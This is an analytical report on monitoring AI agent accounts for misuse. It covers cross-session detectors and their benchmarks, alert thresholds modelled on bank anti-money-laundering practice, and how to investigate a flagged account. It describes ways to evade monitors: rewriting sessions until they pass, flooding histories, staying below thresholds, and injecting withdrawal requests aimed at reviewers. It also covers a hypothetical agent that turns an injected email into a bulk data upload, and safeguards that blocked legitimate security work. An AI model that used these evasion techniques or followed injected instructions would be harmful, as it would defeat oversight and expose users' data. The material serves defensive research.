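The percentages fit an even split of 168 attacks and 168 harmless histories. If that is right, Magnet caught 126 attacks with six false alarms, the compressed history caught 121 with seven, and the separate verdicts caught 75 with three. Nearly all of the improvement over separate verdicts came from looking across sessions. Magnet's inventory caught only five more attacks than the compressed history, which is too few to show that it is the better method.

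Isak and Dressman also argue that an attacker can more easily confuse a detector that uses a compressed history. They report in their introduction that such a detector loses accuracy when harmless sessions dilute the attack, but their results don't support this. When they added harmless sessions, they found all the detectors "relatively invariant" to them.

Flooding the history with copies of one attack session had a clearer effect. With 25 copies, the compressed history's recall fell from 59% to 43%, presumably because the copies filled most of its 20 places, while Magnet's fell from 73% to 66%. But the results with fewer copies were erratic. With 15, the compressed history caught 71% of attacks and Magnet only 62%. In principle, duplicates cannot change Magnet's inventory, so its variation between 62% and 73% must come from the sampling or from the model that marks the components. With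 that much noise, a three-point lead in recall means little. A provider could also delete exact copies before filling the buffer, as Brown, Bhargav and colleagues do, though an attacker could reword them.

A more serious limitation is that the harmless histories came from a public collection of ordinary ChatGPT conversations and from failed attack runs. Few people chatting with ChatGPT build login pages and set up mail servers in the same month, but many web developers do. Six false alarms in 168 imply a false-positive rate of 3.6%, but the rate could be much higher among people who use agents for work. Even at 3.6%, the provider in the earlier example would flag about 3,600 innocent accounts to find 75 guilty ones.

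The attackers in the test were also unusually easy to detect. They stuck to one account, although banned users often operate several, and they did not change their behaviour to avoid detection. An attacker who knew about the inventory could write the email by hand, or get it from an open-weight model, and stay one component below the threshold. The method also covers only attacks that an expert has already broken down into components, so a provider would also need a more open-ended method, such as Anthropic's hierarchical summaries.

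### When attackers rewrite their sessions

*Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026) tested monitors against attacks that a model had rewritten to avoid detection. The benchmark contains 26 attacks spread over many sessions, 14 ordinary harmless histories, and 14 harmless histories that resemble attacks, such as a long run of routine approvals followed by one more approval request. In the original version, a monitor that judged each session separately could detect every attack. Azarafrooz then had a stronger model reword each session the monitor had flagged until the monitor passed it, up to six times. The model had to preserve details such as web addresses and file names, which a monitor comparing sessions could use to link them.

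The table shows how three monitors performed, all of them running on the same Claude model.

| What the monitor reads | Original attacks caught | Rewritten attacks caught | False alarms on attack-like histories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each session separately | 26 of 26 | 14 of 26 | 9 of 14 (64%) |
| The full log | 23 of 26 | 13 of 26 | 7 of 14 (50%) |
| The 50 top-ranked messages | 25 of 26 | 19 of 26 | 3 of 14 (21%) |

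Azarafrooz warns that the figures only indicate a direction because the samples are so small. Surprisingly, reading all the logs together did not help, even though they took up at most 15% of the text the model could handle at once. After the rewriting, most sessions read like authorised work, and the monitor seems to have treated the whole log as authorised. It caught five attacks that the session-by-session monitor missed, but missed six that the other caught. Running both would have caught 19 attacks, the same number as the ranked buffer, but with more false alarms.

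The false alarms in Azarafrooz's test are probably a better guide to work accounts than the six in Magnet's, because Azarafrooz deliberately included harmless histories that look suspicious. Even the best of the three monitors flagged one in five of these harmless histories.

Isak and Dressman's compressed-history detector differs from Azarafrooz's method, though they present it as his. His keeps 50 messages and ranks them by how surprising they are, while theirs keeps 20 and ranks them by resemblance to known attacks. Magnet's narrow lead is therefore over their version, and the results don't show how Magnet would compare with Azarafrooz's.

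A monitor that reads users' text also gives them a chance to influence its verdict. In some of Azarafrooz's attacks, the user claims in a final session that the earlier ones were part of an authorised security drill and asks the reviewer to withdraw the alert. If the monitor withdraws it, he counts the attack as missed, because the monitor cannot check the claim. Other attacks split an instruction to the reviewer across several sessions, so it becomes readable only when the monitor joins the logs. Magnet is less exposed because it reads only what the agent produced, though a user could presumably get the agent to repeat the instruction.

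### Would the inventory eventually flag every busy professional?

If old entries are never removed from an account's inventory of components, the inventory can only grow. A freelance web developer who builds a customer login page in January, a newsletter template in March and a mail server in June, each for a different client, would then have most of the components for phishing.

The risk of flagging a harmless user grows quickly with use. Suppose each of the four components in the earlier example has a 1% chance of appearing for innocent reasons in any session, independently of the others. The chance that a harmless user has at least three of them is 0.3% after 10 sessions, 53% after 100, and 99% after 300, at which point the flag mainly indicates heavy use of the product.

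Brown, Bhargav and colleagues ran into a related problem when six testers spent two months attacking their monitor. The monitor kept ambiguous sessions in memory too long, which caused many false alarms. The researchers responded by removing duplicates and passing only the most suspicious sessions to the model that makes the final decision. Magnet cannot easily do the same, because its central idea is that a component may matter even if it did not look suspicious.

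The obvious remedy is to let components expire. If the developer runs 40 sessions a month and each component expires after 30 days, the chance of having three components at any time is about 11%, and it no longer rises with every month of use. The chance of being flagged at some point during the year would still be higher than 11%. An attacker can also wait for components to expire, but then has to keep the files and work more slowly. Rare components, such as working malware, could last longer than common ones, such as a login form that thousands of customers request.

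Another reason to set a limit is that an inventory takes only a few bits per account, so a provider might keep it for years after deleting the sessions behind it. The provider could then flag someone because of a login form from two years ago that no reviewer can look at and the customer may not remember. Unless the provider keeps the evidence too, it should delete each mark along with the session that produced it.

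The main weakness, which expiry does not address, is that the OR operation ignores whether the components belong together. It treats a login page for a bakery and a newsletter for a gym the same way as a copy of a bank's login page and an email to that bank's customers, which may well be a phishing kit. A model could check whether the flagged components share a target, a web address or a file, which would clear many developers with little extra work. An attacker might respond by using placeholder names and filling in the real ones later, so the lack of a match would not prove that an account is innocent.

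The provider also has to choose whose sessions to combine. In a company of 500 people, the marketing team writes email templates, developers build login pages and the IT department runs the servers, so an inventory for the whole organisation would fill up almost immediately. The banks' treatment of businesses with a common owner suggests keeping each user's inventory separate by default, and combining them only if there is evidence that the users are working together. This requires the business customer to tell the provider which user sent each request.

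Knowing a customer's line of work would also help. FinCEN's *Suspicious Activity Reporting Structuring* tells banks that their monitoring cannot be "one size fits all" and must reflect the nature of their customers. A provider could compare a developer's inventory with those of other developers, or require more components before flagging a security firm that tests clients' staff with simulated phishing. Otherwise, the firm's work could fill every column of the inventory, because a simulated phishing kit and a real one may be identical. Isak and Dressman suggest keeping evidence of intent separate from the inventory, so that a provider can consider both. For the security firm, a signed agreement with the client would be better evidence of intent than anything in the session.

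PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026) reports that the Treasury is considering letting banks give more weight to how long they have known a customer, and raising reporting thresholds. The $10,000 threshold dates from 1970, and the *STREAMLINE Act*, a bill in the U.S. Congress, would raise it to $30,000. Roland (2026), in *US FinCEN chief pressed by lawmakers of both parties to raise AML*, reports support in both parties for an increase. Inflation has made the threshold easier for honest customers to cross. A threshold set at a fixed number of components would also become easier for honest users to cross as they gave agents more of their work.

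An AI provider could likewise be slower to flag a customer who has done the same kind of work for years. But a thief with that customer's API key would benefit from the same leniency, so it should cover only the kind of work the customer usually does. If a bakery's account has produced nothing but order forms for two years and then produces three components of a phishing kit in a week, its long record makes the change more suspicious.

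## Setting alert thresholds and budgeting for false alarms

Whatever scoring method it uses, a provider has to decide how high an account's score must be before a person reviews it. A lower threshold catches more offenders but also gives reviewers more innocent customers' accounts to check.

### One monitor, two thresholds

Suppose a provider has 1,000,000 active accounts and 200 of them misuse its agent in a given month, a base rate of 0.02%. The table compares two thresholds for the same monitor, assuming a reviewer spends 20 minutes on each alert.

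| | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 90% | 70% |
| False-positive rate | 0.5% | 0.05% |
| Offenders among the alerts | 180 | 140 |
| Innocent accounts among the alerts | About 5,000 | About 500 |
| Precision | 3.5% | 22% |
| Review time | About 1,730 hours | About 213 hours |

A false-positive rate of half a percent sounds excellent, yet at the low threshold about 28 of every 29 alerts are false alarms.

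The low threshold takes just under 10 hours of review per offender, but the high threshold would have caught most of those offenders too. Moving from the high threshold to the low one adds about 1,513 hours of review and finds 40 more offenders. For each additional offender, reviewers spend about 38 more hours and look through about 112 more innocent accounts.

If a full-time reviewer works 160 hours a month, the provider needs eleven reviewers at the low threshold and one or two at the high one. Eleven is manageable, but a provider with 100 million accounts and the same error rates would need about 1,100 at the low threshold.

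The 20-minute figure comes from FinCEN's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Proposed Renewal; Comment Request* (2020), which estimates that staff at a financial institution take 20 minutes to decide whether a case deserves a suspicious activity report, and another 25 minutes to write down their reasons if it doesn't. If the provider's reviewers also spent 25 minutes recording why they had cleared each innocent account, the low threshold would take about 3,800 hours and the high one about 420. FinCEN's estimate also excludes the time spent discarding obvious false alarms and collecting documents.

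A provider doesn't know its base rate in advance. If 1,000 of the accounts were misusing the product instead of 200, precision at the low threshold would be about 15%. If only 20 were, it would be under 0.4%. A fall in precision may therefore mean that the monitor has got worse or that fewer accounts are misusing the product.

### Why a 10% false-positive rate is unusable

If the provider in the example applied Pramod and colleagues' 10% false-alarm limit to accounts, it would get about 100,000 false alarms a month, enough work for over 200 full-time reviewers. Even if the monitor caught all 200 offenders, a reviewer who handled 24 alerts a day would see an offender about once a month. Applying the limit to sessions would be worse, because an innocent customer who ran 20 sessions would have an 88% chance of being flagged at least once.

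The 10% limit makes sense for a benchmark because very low rates are hard to measure. To be 95% confident that a monitor's false-positive rate is below 0.05%, a researcher would need to run it on about 6,000 harmless sessions without a false alarm. That is nearly as many sessions as the whole benchmark contains, including the harmful ones. A provider has far more harmless traffic and should test on it, because the monitor that catches the most harmful sessions at a 10% false-positive rate may not be the best one at 0.05%.

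Scores can also be too coarse. If 2% of harmless sessions contain a message that gets the top score of 10, any threshold low enough to trigger alerts will flag at least 2% of harmless sessions.

### How heavy use multiplies errors

If a monitor wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless sessions and its errors are independent, an innocent account with n sessions has a 1 − 0.999ⁿ chance of getting at least one flag. That chance is about 1% for 10 sessions and 26% for 300. A developer who starts 15 sessions each working day reaches 300 in a month.

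If the provider opened an alert after a single flag, it would spend much of its time investigating its busiest customers. Keeping the chance of a false alert on an innocent 300-session account to 0.5% would require a monitor that wrongly flags only about one session in 60,000. Requiring more flags before opening an alert is easier. An innocent account with 300 sessions has about a 3.7% chance of collecting at least two flags and a 0.36% chance of collecting at least three.

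But errors on one account are rarely independent, because people tend to do the same kind of work every day. The same average rate of 0.1% could come from a monitor that flags 10% of the sessions of one customer in a hundred, perhaps those who test software for flaws, and never flags anyone else. After 300 sessions, only 1% of innocent accounts would have a flag, rather than 26%. But each of those accounts would have about 30 flags, so requiring three would not help them. A provider needs to know which pattern it has before it chooses a rule, and it can find out by counting the false alarms on each account.

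### What happened to banks' alerts

The Bank Policy Institute's *Getting to Effectiveness*, a 2018 survey of 19 large US banks by their trade group, counted about 16 million alerts and over 640,000 suspicious activity reports (SARs) in 2017, or about one SAR for every 25 alerts. FinCEN points out that the banks counted only money-laundering alerts but included fraud SARs, so the true yield was probably lower. Thirteen banks estimated that 42% of the alerts serious enough to become cases ended in a SAR. Staff therefore appear to have dismissed roughly nine alerts in ten at first look.

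Banks that kept track said that law enforcement followed up on a median of 4% of their reports. This figure can miss some uses of the reports, because a bank only notices a follow-up if an investigator contacts it, and investigators can search FinCEN's database without the bank knowing. They ran more than 63.9 million searches in the 2025 fiscal year, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). A report that nobody follows up on may also be correct, since the police may lack the time to pursue it or the sum may be small.

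Newer US figures mostly start from investigations and look back for reports. FinCEN received 4.8 million SARs in fiscal 2025, up from 4.3 million three years earlier. Of the investigations that the tax authority's criminal division opened that year, 88.6% had a main subject who appeared in at least one bank report of some kind, but only 11.7% started from such a report. Reports therefore seem to add to existing cases much more often than they start new ones. About 20,000 SARs, or 0.4% of the year's total, named subjects in five FBI programmes, though more than 460 agencies have access to the database and may use a report years later.

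No official figure gives the share of suspicious activity reports (SARs) that prove useful. *Bank Secrecy Act* (2022), from the federal audit agency GAO, found that law enforcement agencies usually don't track which reports help, so FinCEN cannot tell banks. In FinCEN's 2025 user survey, 91% of respondents found the data valuable. But GAO's *Anti-Money Laundering* (2024) found response rates of only 2% to 10% in the surveys from 2018 to 2022, and FinCEN warns that low response may limit the usefulness of the latest results.

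Some European figures are based on the reports. Europol's analysis of 2014 data, described in BusinessLIVE's *Of all money-laundering transactions in Europe, only 10% are investigated* (2017), covered almost a million reports. SecurityBrief UK cites later national figures from a study of anti-money-laundering systems.

| Reports | Outcome counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| US banks, 2017 | Law enforcement followed up with the bank | Median of 4% |
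| European banks, 2014 | Police investigated | About 10% |
| Netherlands, 2024 | Authorities classed the report as suspicious | Under 3.5% |
| France | Authorities regarded the report as actionable | About 5% |
| Germany | Law enforcement investigated | 15% |

The rows measure different things. Dutch institutions, for instance, must report transactions that are merely unusual, and the authorities then decide which are suspicious, so the reporting rule partly explains the low Dutch share. Still, all the shares are low, even though bank staff had already reviewed the reports. US banks also have a reason to file too many reports, because examiners judge them on counts of things such as alerts and reports, as Baer complained to the Senate in *Testimony of Greg Baer*.

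A threshold that nobody revisits can produce many reports that go unused, even when the rule requires no judgement, as with banks' reports of cash transactions above $10,000. Between 2014 and 2023, while that threshold stayed unchanged, law enforcement accessed about 5.4% of the reports, according to RegReport's *Report recommends raising threshold for filing cash transaction reports* (2024). GAO calculated that adjusting the threshold for inflation would have raised it to about $72,880 by 2023 and cut the number of reports by at least 90% in each year since 2014.

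Raising a threshold reduces the number of reports less where staff also use judgement. In an analysis for GAO, FinCEN found that doubling the dollar thresholds would have reduced cash reports by 65% in 2018 but suspicious activity reports by only 21%.

### What the reviews cost

FinCEN estimated that each SAR takes 1.98 staff hours, while the Bank Policy Institute (2024) estimated 21.41, about eleven times as many. FinCEN did not count running the monitoring system, reviewing alerts or building cases, because it lacked the data. The Bank Policy Institute divided the total hours of alert reviewers, investigators and report writers at 15 large banks by the number of reports filed. It represents banks that want lighter requirements, but its method is closer to what an AI provider needs because it includes the time spent on alerts that don't result in a report, which is most of the work.

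By that measure, the provider in the example does rather well, spending under 10 hours per offender. But I am wary of the comparison, because a SAR records only a suspicion, while the example assumes that 20 minutes is enough to recognise an offender with certainty.

### Measured rates and promised improvements

The 2018 survey supports a false-positive rate of around 95% to 98% for bank alerts, but staff discard most false alerts before anyone files a report. CEPS (2021), a European think tank, repeats the common claim that this share of what banks detect is false. It adds that banks pass these false positives on to the authorities, which is not true of most of them. A report that led to no investigation was not necessarily wrong.

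Claims about improvement are harder to check. HKMA's *Supporting A.I. Adoption in Fighting Financial Crime* (2026), from Hong Kong's banking regulator, describes a global bank that replaced fixed rules with a machine-learning system. The system reportedly reduced false positives by 60% and detected two to four times as much suspicious activity. If 4% of a bank's alerts had been good, those changes would raise that share to between 17% and 29%. But the figures are the bank's own, and the case study doesn't explain how the bank measured them.

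McKinsey's *How agentic AI can change the way banks fight financial crime* projects productivity gains of 200% to 2,000% when AI agents handle cases from start to finish. McKinsey bases this estimate on its own experience and on one person supervising 20 or more agents. The figure measures how much work gets done, so a system could close alerts much faster while clearing the wrong people. Earlier efforts also give some reason for caution, since a survey of banks in Europe and the Middle East found that the share of alerts that became reports had not improved since 2014 (EY, 2018).

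In another HKMA example, a digital bank began checking the photographs people submit when they open accounts. It found the same unknown person in pictures from several fraudulent customers, and similar furniture or the same kind of passing vehicle across more than 200 accounts. Transaction alerts fell by 25%, largely because the bank had kept offenders out. An AI provider shouldn't expect the same reduction from better sign-up checks. In the earlier example, offenders produce only 3.5% of the alerts at the low threshold, so removing all of them would barely shorten the queue.

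### Separate thresholds for different customers

Banks divide customers into segments and set a threshold for each, because a cash deposit that is routine for a restaurant would be odd for a student. An AI provider could similarly set different thresholds for a security firm and for somebody who signed up yesterday.

Suppose 10,000 of the million accounts belong to security firms, and the low threshold flags 30% of them because their ordinary work looks like an attack. These firms would hold 1% of the accounts but produce 3,000 of the 5,000 false alarms. If a higher threshold for verified firms flagged only 3% of them, reviewers would save 900 hours a month. If five of the 200 offenders were in this group, the higher threshold would miss at most those five, so under the low threshold reviewers would spend at least 180 extra hours for each additional offender caught.

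As with long-standing customers, the leniency should cover only the work these firms normally do, such as scanning networks and writing exploits. It should not apply to fake dating profiles, for example, because security firms have no more reason than anyone else to run them.

New consumer accounts need the opposite treatment. Banned users often return under new identities, so these accounts probably contain more than their share of offenders. If 50,000 new accounts held 100 of the 200 offenders, precision among them at the low threshold would be about 26%, and the provider could set the threshold for them even lower. It may have to, because a score that accumulates over time starts at zero for a new customer. But honest new customers would then face the most suspicion while they are deciding whether to stay.

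A segment can also be based on little more than prejudice. The banks in the 2018 survey classed about 2.36 million customers as "high risk", but filed reports on a median of about 6% of them, and law enforcement followed up on 0.3%. An AI provider that set a lower threshold for customers from certain countries could likewise burden many people to find very few offenders. It should check what each segment's alerts lead to, and merge segments whose results don't differ.

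### Sampling on both sides of the threshold

Banks check a threshold by reviewing random samples of activity just above and just below it. They can raise the threshold if almost nothing just above it is suspicious, and should lower it if a good deal just below it is.

Sampling activity below the alert threshold may produce unwelcome results. US prosecutors said in 2018 that U.S. Bank had capped the number of alerts based on how many staff it had to review them. When the bank sampled transactions below its thresholds, 30% to 80% of those it reviewed led to suspicious activity reports, but it stopped the sampling instead of lifting the caps.

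An AI provider can use a sample of accounts to estimate the review time needed to find each remaining offender, by dividing the 20 minutes per review by the share of offenders in the sample. In the example, 40 of the roughly 4,540 accounts between the two thresholds are offenders, or 0.9%, which gives the 38 hours per offender calculated earlier. A random sample of 500 of these accounts would contain about four offenders, enough for a rough estimate.

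Sampling works less well below the low threshold, where only 20 offenders remain among nearly 995,000 accounts. Suppose ten of them are in the 5,000 accounts just under the threshold. A sample of 500 of those accounts would contain one offender on average, but about 35% of the time it would contain none. A sample with no offenders is therefore weak evidence, and the provider would have to combine samples from several months.

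Sampling below the threshold also means reading the sessions of people whom no monitor has flagged. A provider whose terms let staff read content only after a flag would have to make an exception and tell its customers. It could reduce the intrusion by having a model summarise the sampled accounts and letting staff open only those that look suspicious. But the model may miss the same offenders that the monitor missed, whom the sample is meant to find.

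### Adding a second check

A provider can also improve precision while keeping the threshold low, by having a slower, more accurate model check every alert before a person does. Suppose this model dismisses 90% of the innocent accounts and 5% of the offenders. Reviewers would then receive about 500 innocent accounts and 171 offenders, and would need about 224 hours. Reviewing the alerts from the high threshold takes nearly as long and finds only 140 offenders.

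This calculation assumes that the model doesn't make the same mistakes as the monitor. If both react to the word "exploit", the second check will pass most of the first one's false alarms. A regional bank in HKMA's case studies uses a similar sequence, in which one model ranks the alerts from the bank's ordinary monitoring and another then assesses the customer's wider activity and connections. The bank kept its old monitoring running in parallel, which would let it see what each system missed.

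### Recording why a threshold changed

US examiners expect a bank to be able to explain its thresholds, show why they suit its risks, and test them periodically. A useful record of a threshold change gives the old and new values, the samples used to justify it, the expected effect on alerts and missed cases, and who approved it. This makes it harder to quietly raise a threshold just to shorten a long alert queue.

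AI providers need these records even more because their systems change often. A new version of the monitor may score a session 8 when the old one scored it 6, so an unchanged threshold would produce many more alerts. A new agent can have a similar effect by working differently, for instance by running more commands per task. Before switching, the provider can run both versions on the same traffic and choose a new threshold that keeps the workload or the recall steady.

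Customers are unlikely to see any of this. OpenAI says only that its enforcement thresholds differ between products and will keep changing. Publishing exact thresholds would help attackers stay just below them, but an outside auditor could check the records without making them public.

### Who pays for false alarms

False alarms affect reviewers first, making them bored and more likely to make mistakes. At a precision of 3.5%, a reviewer who cleared every account without reading it would be right more than 96% of the time. A bank in HKMA's case studies blamed its old rules for "alert fatigue" and for the risk of missing what mattered. If tired reviewers wrongly cleared one offender in five, the low threshold's effective recall would fall from 90% to 72%. If reviewers with fewer alerts made few such mistakes, the provider would be spending eight times as many hours at the low threshold as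 at the high one for almost no benefit.

False alarms affect customers who do security work more than they affect others. OpenAI expected this when it launched GPT-5.3-Codex with a monitor whose alerts on difficult test cases were mostly wrong. It called account-level enforcement "a relatively coarse-grained tool" and acknowledged that the monitor would probably flag some important and valuable work. OpenAI's *Trusted access for cyber* warned that developers and security professionals might be affected while the company adjusted its classifiers.

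By April 2026, users of Codex had publicly reported dozens of false positives, according to *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (2026). Repeated flags could cause OpenAI to send all of an account's requests to a less capable model until the user obtained trusted access or the restriction ended. Nobody outside OpenAI can estimate the false-positive rate from these reports, because they don't know how many people the monitor flagged, and many of those affected may not have complained.

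./techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026) describes an engineer asking Anthropic's Claude Code to look for easy security improvements in a product they were responsible for. Claude Code found a flaw that needed a one-line fix, and then the safeguards stopped the work. To get an exemption, the engineer would have had to wait several business days, submit an identity document and give up any exemption from data retention. This is one angry account, but it shows a harm that a provider's figures would miss, because the provider would count a single false alarm even if the flaw stayed open for days.

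Incident responders have the same difficulty and less time to deal with it. A Russian news report, *ИИ отказался расследовать инцидент. Фильтры безопасности начали мешать разбирать реальные атаки* (Antipov, 2026), describes safety filters hindering people who were analysing real attacks.

False alarms can harm victims by delaying the review of real cases. OpenAI lists this among the remaining risks of GPT-5.3-Codex, warning that false positives create a "needle-in-a-haystack" problem that can delay the detection of malicious users. Suppose the provider in the example has six reviewers, who can handle 2,880 alerts a month. At the low threshold, the backlog would grow by about 2,300 alerts a month. After three months, a new alert would wait more than two months if reviewers took the oldest first. By comparison, the login-token thieves described earlier needed about 34 hours. A provider with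 so few reviewers would protect more people with the high threshold, even though that threshold misses 60 offenders instead of 20.

Ranking the queue lets reviewers start with the accounts that are most likely to be involved in misuse and could do the most damage soonest, and leave suspected spam for later. But if reviewers never reach the alerts at the bottom, the provider has in effect raised its threshold without recording the change, and its official recall figure is wrong.

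### When low precision is worth accepting

Whether 38 staff hours is too much to spend on catching one more offender depends on what the offender would have done. FinCEN's 2020 estimates work out at about $38 per staff hour, which would make the cost roughly $1,400. People who can recognise malware earn more than that, but even $10,000 would be worth spending to stop a ransomware attack on a hospital, though not to stop someone writing fake restaurant reviews. A provider should therefore set separate thresholds for different harms as well as for different customers.

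Biological weapons are the clearest case for accepting low precision. ABC News' *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic said in September 2026 it had blocked research that could have led to such weapons. Suppose two of the million accounts were doing such research, and a dedicated monitor caught both with a false-positive rate of 0.05%. Precision would be only 0.4%, but the roughly 500 alerts would take about 167 hours to review, or one specialist working full time. Most companies that sell such a model should be able to afford that.

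However, the same reasoning can justify almost anything. Reviewing all one million accounts every month would cost about $12.7 million at FinCEN's rate. By this calculation, that would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of a $10 billion disaster by just over a tenth of a percentage point, but nobody can estimate such a chance that precisely. The calculation also leaves out the privacy of a million people and the offenders those reviewers would otherwise have caught.

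Low precision is much easier to defend if an alert leads only to careful human review. At the low threshold, a stranger reads some of the sessions of 112 more innocent people for each additional offender found, and most of those people will never know. If the alert automatically suspended accounts, those 112 people would lose their tools, perhaps in the middle of a job. A provider can therefore use a low threshold to decide whom to investigate, but it needs much stronger evidence to impose a penalty.

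## Investigating a flagged account

An alert gives a reviewer a score and some flagged sessions, and the reviewer has to work out what happened and who or what caused it. The account holder may be responsible, but it is also possible that someone else was using the account, that a web page or email hijacked the agent, or that the agent did more than anyone asked.

A hypothetical recruitment agency with ten staff has an AI agent that goes through its inbox every evening. The owner has given it a standing instruction to clear the backlog and send clients whatever they need. One night the agent copies 6,200 candidates' files, including passport scans, from the agency's database and uploads them to a file-sharing site the account has never used before. The monitor flags the session as data theft, and the provider opens an alert.

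### Rebuilding the session

The reviewer should start by copying the record, because the provider may soon delete it. If logs are kept for 30 days, the log of a 25-day-old session will be deleted in five days. The copy should include the user's instructions, everything the agent read, each tool call and its result, the sign-in records, and the versions of the model and monitor in use at the time. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, warns that people may blame a user's instruction when the decisive input was untrusted data from a tool. This mistake is more likely if the record contains only the agent's final action.

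Earlier sessions matter too, because many agents keep notes from one session to the next. The survey cites an experiment in which the effects of poisoned shared memory looked like those of a misaligned model. The provider may not be able to access some of these notes. Gruber and Hilgert (2026), in *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, examined what OpenClaw, a popular open-source assistant, leaves on its user's computer. The session transcripts were the richest source, containing the conversation, the model's reasoning and the tool calls. But OpenClaw kept its long-term memory and scheduled tasks in separate files. The model's provider receives only what the assistant sends to the model, so it may never see the schedule that started a session.

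The reviewer then puts the events in order and notes where each one came from.

| Time | Event | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| 23:31 | The session starts on its nightly schedule | Owner |
| 23:36 | The agent opens an email asking for a client's candidate files for an audit, with an upload link | Outside sender |
| 23:38 | The agent searches the database for that client and gets an error | Agent |
| 23:39 | The agent exports the whole database instead | Agent |
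| 23:41 | The agent uploads the export to the link | Agent, following the email |

### Trying the innocent explanation

At the lower threshold in the earlier example, about 28 of every 29 alerts were false alarms, so the reviewer should expect to find an innocent explanation and look seriously for one. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) also lists, as one possible cause of an incident, a properly working model producing something harmful without any attack.

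An innocent explanation is useful if it predicts something the reviewer can check. If the agency's client really is preparing for an audit, the log should contain earlier emails from the same person, and the uploaded files should belong to that client. The reviewer finds the sender's name in older emails, though with a slightly different address, so the email may be genuine. But the client has only about 40 candidates, so an audit cannot explain the size of the export.

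Accounts that a provider flags as suspicious are often used for ordinary work. Anthropic searched 30 days of activity associated with institutions of adversarial states and found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

### Looking for linked activity

Next, the reviewer looks for other accounts that share a payment card, a network address or an unusual session detail. An automatic search finds the upload link nowhere else. This is only mildly reassuring, because a fraudster could create a new link for every target.

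Links between accounts can also implicate people who have done nothing harmful. Anthropic identified nine accounts belonging to a group of Russia-based freelancers who were building software for a swarm of attack drones. Eight had done only ordinary freelance work. A reviewer looking at one of those eight alone would have found nothing wrong, and would have been mistaken about most of the group if they assumed all nine were developing weapons. Anthropic says it banned every account it could link to the group, which would include those eight.

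### Severity, confidence and the case file

Severity is how much harm the activity did or could do. Confidence is how sure the reviewer is that a particular person meant to do it. In the recruitment agency's case, severity is high because thousands of passport scans are now on an unknown website, but confidence that the owner intended this is low. If the reviewer combined the two into a single score of five out of ten, the agency would look much like someone who had definitely sent a small amount of spam. The provider should contact the agency within the hour because the severity is high, but only high confidence could justify a penalty.

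Guru and colleagues at Anthropic developed a risk score that runs from 0 to 100 and adds together the threat the user poses, how much the model contributed, and the actual or potential impact. They add these parts because multiplying them would reduce the total to zero whenever one was zero. In their example, an inexperienced user who accidentally produces an exploit that can spread by itself still gets a score, despite having essentially no harmful intent. That is sensible if the aim is to decide what defenders should look at, but the score would be badly misleading as a measure of guilt.

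A bank analyst's case file similarly contains the alert, what the bank knows about the customer, the relevant transactions, any explanation for them, and the decision. If the bank files a report, the analyst describes who did what, when, where, how, and why it looks suspicious. The analyst can compare the activity with the purpose the customer gave when opening the account, but an AI provider usually has to infer the purpose from past sessions.

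The provider's file also needs to show where each instruction came from, as the timeline above does, and which explanations the reviewer rejected and why. For the agency, the reviewer might write, "Deliberate theft by the owner is unlikely because he already has access to the database. I would reconsider if he controls the file-sharing account." A colleague can check that reasoning, which would not be possible if the note said only "violated data theft policy". Writing it takes about 25 minutes for each cleared case, if FinCEN's estimate for banks is a guide, but a provider that skips it will have little record of why it made the decision if the customer complains.

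### User, intruder, injection or agent?

| Who or what caused the harm | Evidence for it | What could mislead the reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| The account holder | They wrote or approved the harmful step, reworded it after a refusal, or used the results later | They may have planted an email to look like a victim |
| An intruder | A new device, network or use of a key; work unlike the customer's, sometimes at the same time as it | The customer may be travelling, or the thief may imitate them |
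| A prompt injection | Text the agent read came before the action and contains details missing from the user's instruction | The agent may have read the text and ignored it |
| The agent exceeding its instructions | Neither the user nor anything the agent read called for the action | The provider may have lost the record of an injection |

An intruder is unlikely in the recruitment agency's case, because the session started on schedule from the usual laptop and nobody had edited the standing instruction for three weeks. The reviewer can't rule one out, though, since malware on the laptop could produce the same record.

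The owner wrote a careless instruction, but he never mentioned the file-sharing site or an export. He could have sent the email himself to create an excuse, though he hardly needed an agent to copy his own database. An employee without access to the database would have more to gain from sending it, and if one did, the customer would still be the victim.

To test for an injection, the reviewer can replay the session in an isolated copy with invented data. Gruber and Hilgert caution that identical inputs may not produce identical traces, so one replay proves little. Suppose the agent uploads files in 14 of 20 replays with the email and in none of 20 without it. The email then clearly contributed to the upload, but the test cannot show who wrote it. The case is also not quite a typical prompt injection, because the request was in plain view and the owner had told the agent to send clients what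 they needed. If the sender was an impostor, this looks more like ordinary fraud, in which a criminal emails a clerk posing as a client.

The agent also made a mistake of its own. The email asked for one client's files, but when the search failed, the agent sent every client's. Gruber and Hilgert classify agents' actions as instructed, interpreted, self-initiated or indeterminate. Uploading that client's 40 files was an interpretation of what the owner wanted, but sending the other 6,160 looks self-initiated.

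Most likely, then, an outsider supplied the destination and the agent turned a small disclosure into a huge one. The provider should ask the agency whether it knows the sender and help it get the files removed. Whatever the answer, the owner would not be an offender. If the sender is genuine, the agent is mostly to blame. If not, the agency is the victim of a fraud that the agent made much worse.

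Real cases can also have several causes in sequence. One criminal hid instructions in material that an AI company's automated testing system would read, and the system handed over the company's keys to several providers' models. According to Anthropic, the criminal then used the keys for further attacks. A reviewer who saw only those attacks might have blamed the company. Even a reviewer who noticed the theft would have had to check earlier sessions to find the hidden instructions that led to it.

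### The 832 banned accounts

Investigations can also reveal patterns across many accounts. Guru and colleagues drew their 832 accounts from those that Anthropic banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. They included only accounts that automated safeguards or investigators had noticed and whose activity was detailed enough to classify. The researchers summarised what each account had done and matched it to techniques in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, which gave 13,873 observations.

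Of these accounts, 560 (67.3%) had used the models to develop malware. Only 54 (6.5%) had used them for lateral movement, moving from one machine to others inside a victim's network. These 54 had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole sample, and no other technique was as good a marker of a dangerous account. Some of that difference may come from the scoring method, because Anthropic designed the score and gave lateral movement one of the highest risk weights.

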